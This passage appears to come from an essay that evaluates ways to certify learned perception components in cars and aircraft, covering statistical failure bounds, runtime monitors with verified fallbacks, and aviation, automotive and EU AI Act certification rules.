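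To certify the chain in use, Li runs it on fresh labelled cases, counts those in which either step fails, and applies the Clopper-Pearson bound. With audits of 397 cases for one dataset and 109 for the other, the bounds on the failure rate averaged 12.4%. With 3,500 and 1,376 cases, they averaged 8.6%. Li describes the 8.6% average as 13.7% tighter than the sum, but the sum is guaranteed only on average over calibrations, whereas each audit bound applies to a particular chain. Even with the larger audits, only 38 of the 60 chains that Li calibrated had a bound below 10%.

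An auditor who has only separate records for each step gets a weaker result. In Li's larger audits, the bounds for the two steps added up to 10.6% on average, and subtracting a certified minimum for their joint failures lowered this to 9.9%. With three or more steps, subtracting the joint failures of every pair can make the bound too low. If three steps always fail together with probability $p$, the sum is $3p$ and the three pairs also add up to $3p$, so the result would be zero instead of $p$. Li subtracts only enough pairs to link all the steps without forming a loop. In this example that means two pairs, which gives the correct value. Joint failure rates for pairs don't generally determine how often the whole chain fails. Li constructs two cases in which three steps each fail half the time and each pair fails together 27% of the time, but the chain fails in 73% of runs in one case and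 96% in the other.

Li's experiments also suggest that buying a backup network from another supplier may not make its failures independent of the first network's. On one dataset, the failures of the two steps had a correlation of 0.513 when the same language model performed both, and 0.509 when different models did. On the other dataset, the correlation was close to zero either way. Li concludes that some cases are hard for every model. This evidence about backups is indirect because the two steps were different tasks. Li proved the results for longer chains but tested only chains of two steps.

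### Enclosing the component

Bloomfield and Rushby favour a design in which ordinary software guards the learned component, so that the system can use the component without relying on it for safety. The case for this is strong because engineers have decades of experience in making small programs reliable, whereas a proof about a large neural network that processes camera images is out of reach and tests cannot support very low failure probabilities. The network can be a black box, and its developers can retrain it without changing the software that keeps people safe.

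ASTM F3269, an industry standard for aircraft, describes such a runtime-assurance design, which He and Schumann adapt for their aircraft. The design treats every output of the learned component as untrustworthy, even when the component's inputs are sound. A monitor, written as ordinary software and certified separately, checks the component throughout operation. A switch passes the component's commands to the rest of the system unless the monitor finds a problem, in which case the switch transfers control to a verified fallback. The fallback usually has fewer capabilities. For example, it may stop the aircraft instead of continuing to taxi.

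The monitor has to act while the fallback can still succeed. For the braking component, suppose that a radar measures the distance $d$ to the nearest solid object ahead. The fallback brakes at $a$ metres per second squared after a delay of $\tau$ seconds. If the car travels at speed $v$ and must stop with a gap $g$, the monitor has to switch no later than when

$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} + g.$$

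At 50 km/h, with $a = 8$, a delay of 0.3 seconds and a gap of 3 metres, this distance is 19.2 metres. If the radar is accurate, the car stops in time for every stationary object that it detects at or beyond this distance, whatever the network does. The proof takes a few lines of algebra and doesn't use the network's weights, so it holds even if someone has hidden a fault in the network.

The failure probabilities can be multiplied, however, only if the failures are independent. In that case, if the network fails in one encounter in 1,000 and the monitor misses one dangerous situation in 1,000, the system fails in one encounter in a million. To show directly that the monitor misses at most one in 1,000 of the network's failures, an assessor would have to observe 4,603 of those failures without a miss. They occur about once in 1,000 encounters, so the test takes about 4.6 million encounters,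 as many as testing the whole system against a limit of one in a million. Disabling the network and staging ordinary encounters is much quicker, but it doesn't test the monitor in the conditions that make the network fail.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse "Two-Channel" Systems…*, offer a way to avoid this problem for simple monitors. They use the probability that the monitor contains any fault, instead of its failure rate. If the network fails in one encounter in 1,000, and the assessor can justify a 99.9% probability that the monitor is free of faults, their argument gives a probability of at most one in a million that both fail in the same encounter, without assuming that their failures are independent. This is the best argument for keeping the monitor simple, because an assessor can justify such a probability only for a simple program. But the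 argument covers only faults in the program, and a fault-free program can still miss a pedestrian who reflects too little of the radar signal.

The fallback must also be safe wherever the switch may happen. An aircraft taxiing slowly can stop, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new danger. Frequent switching is also a problem, so He and Schumann's example rule changes to another network only after the image has been poor for ten seconds. That delay may be acceptable on a taxiway, but a car at 50 km/h would travel 139 metres before the switch.

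### Monitors that have to perceive

The main objection is that many monitors need the same information as the component they guard. A monitor that had to recognise pedestrians would be a second braking network, with the same weakness as a learned fog detector that decides whether the car is inside its operational domain. Using radar doesn't solve this problem, because radar detects anything solid, including bridges and drain covers, and braking hard for a drain cover on a motorway can cause a crash. To filter out harmless echoes, engineers have to decide which ones are harmless, and that is also a perception task.

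Pasareanu's worst-case method is one answer, because its monitor does not need a view of the runway. The controller's commands depend only on the network's outputs, so a known starting position and a model of the aircraft's motion are enough to compute which output sequences could take the aircraft off the runway. The monitor rejects those sequences. It is therefore only as reliable as the motion model, and it may stop an aircraft that was in no danger.

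He and Schumann's monitor uses simple measurements, such as the time of day and the blurriness of the image, to decide which of several networks to trust. Assessors can certify the ordinary code that computes these measurements, but the monitor's thresholds come from a statistical analysis of where each network performed well in simulation. The thresholds may rest on an unrepresentative sample even if the code is correct, so He and Schumann claim too much when they say that the monitor gives an "assured result" that the chosen network is safe.

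Some failures also leave visible signs. When Li moved the traffic classifiers from one dataset to the other without recalibrating them, their label sets missed the true label in all 2,000 cases in each of the 12 tests, although one classifier's most likely label was still right 78% of the time. At least 96% of the sets were empty. A monitor can detect an empty set without knowing the true label, but it can't detect a confidently wrong classifier this way.

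A system that behaves cautiously can also rely less on its monitor. The National Academies suggest that a car unable to identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and move closer until it can. If fog limits reliable detection to 12 metres, the stopping formula gives a maximum speed of 35 km/h for the car in the example to stop with its 3-metre gap. This works if the car can measure its own detection range. Measuring that range is easier than determining whether a shape is a pedestrian, but it still depends on perception.

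Enclosure is therefore most convincing where a simple sensor can directly measure the source of danger, such as the distance to a wall or a position on a runway. No simpler sensor can check a network that looks for tumours in X-ray images, so the main safeguard is a doctor, who may also miss the tumour.

### What certifiers accept

Most of the main standards and laws require a documented process, and none requires a mathematical proof about a learned component. The numbers they contain usually apply to whole systems or to hardware.

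In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certification specifications for large aeroplanes, CS-25, limit each catastrophic failure condition to about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour and forbid designs in which a single failure could cause one. The limit applies to conditions such as the loss of all flight control, not to a program. For software, the standard DO-178C prescribes a process of requirements, reviews and tests that becomes stricter as the consequences of failure become worse, but it assigns no failure rate to the result. A supplement, DO-333, allows developers to replace some tests with proofs.

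Levy and Perl, citing work from 2011, report that no airliner crash had been attributed to a failure of software certified under this standard. That record covers failures in which software deviated from its requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software followed its requirements, but these allowed it to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly in response to a single faulty sensor. Checking software against its requirements cannot make up for bad requirements, and learned components often have no written requirements.

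EASA's guidance on machine learning also mainly sets out a process. Its 2021 objectives, as listed by He and Schumann, cover the intended use, the safety assessment, data management, the training process and the reduction of remaining risks. A second edition in 2024 extended the guidance from systems that assist people to systems that work in a team with them. SAE and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write many aviation standards, have been drafting a joint process standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324.

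IEC 61508 has four safety grades. For hardware in continuous use, the highest grade requires fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. For software, the standard lists recommended techniques for each grade, and its 2010 edition advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults for every grade except the lowest. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 guidance report on functional safety and AI, is more permissive and sets no requirements of its own. It separates components into those that existing safety standards can cover, those that need additional measures, and those for which no adequate measures are known.

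ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard on the safety of the intended functionality, addresses a danger typical of learned components: a system can cause harm even when nothing in it is broken. Manufacturers must look for hazardous scenarios, reduce them, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They set the acceptance criteria and test targets themselves, since the standard requires a numerical target but doesn't specify its value. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds a process for AI in vehicles, including requirements for data and an argument that the component is safe. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case in which evidence supports every claim.

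The rules for approving automatic emergency braking are more concrete. UN Regulation No. 152, which many countries apply to new cars, prescribes track tests with dummy pedestrians at set speeds and permits up to 10% of those runs to fail. Performance in these few staged encounters is weak evidence of the failure probability in traffic.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, and providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", which the provider also chooses. The Act therefore requires numbers and a process but does not specify which numbers are good enough. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force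 since 27 July 2026 has postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

These two articles largely do not apply to cars and aircraft. Article 2 leaves them to the EU's vehicle and aviation rules, and the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adds to those rules. The obligations of a braking network's supplier therefore come mainly from vehicle law.

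### A public limit and a statistical test

Levy and Perl propose a two-stage certification process. First, a public authority sets the acceptable failure probability δ and the range of conditions, ε, in which it applies. The developer then uses a statistical test to compute an upper bound on the component's failure probability, and the component passes if the bound is at most δ. Independent assessors can repeat the test because it needs only black-box access. The developer must apply again after any major update.

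The proposal's most valuable idea is to separate the two stages. How much risk people should accept is a political question, but suppliers now often answer it themselves when they choose a training objective or test target. Levy and Perl compare setting δ to setting a speed limit, which also means accepting some deaths in exchange for mobility. Publishing δ lets people at risk object before the product is on the road. It also makes human oversight less of an excuse, since people who supervise fast automated systems tend to trust them too much.

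Levy and Perl don't say how the authority should reach its decision. They concede that choosing ε involves judgement and that a poor choice could lead to certifying compliance with a flawed measure. They also concede that new uses of AI may lack the accident records and public agreement that aviation could draw on. This is a reason to start with tasks that people already perform, such as driving, where accident records offer a comparison.

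A further objection concerns how the limit is divided. Levy and Perl split δ among conditions such as glare and lens damage by requiring

$$\sum_i \omega_i\, P(\text{failure} \mid \varepsilon_i) \le \delta,$$

where $\omega_i$ is how often condition $\varepsilon_i$ occurs. If glare turns out to be ten times as common as the developer estimated, its contribution to the risk is ten times as large. A condition missing from the list contributes nothing to the sum, however dangerous it is. An independent body would therefore have to approve both the weights and the list.

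The second stage is weaker than the first because RoMA relies on a fitted bell curve, and a limit of 10⁻⁹ would take an impractical number of samples to test. For limits that testing can reach, the authority could still fix δ and require a different test, such as counting runs without a failure.

Levy and Perl also say that a repeated test "either confirms or defeats" the certificate, but many repeated tests would do neither. Suppose the limit is a failure rate of 0.001 and the assessor runs 4,603 fresh encounters. Zero failures would support the certificate at 99% confidence, and at least 11 would be needed to refute it at the same confidence. One to ten failures would not establish at that confidence whether the component's failure rate is above or below the limit. The law would have to specify who bears the burden of proof in that range and whether the product stays on sale during a longer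 test.

Finally, Levy and Perl apply aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ to the pedestrian detector itself, whereas aviation applies it to a catastrophic condition on the whole aircraft. Not every aircraft part has to meet that limit, because designers can use backups and monitors. Levy and Perl do recommend a runtime monitor that brings the car to a safe stop outside the certified conditions. If the authority instead set the limit for the whole car, a manufacturer could meet it with a mediocre network and a good monitor, provided it could show that the two rarely fail together.
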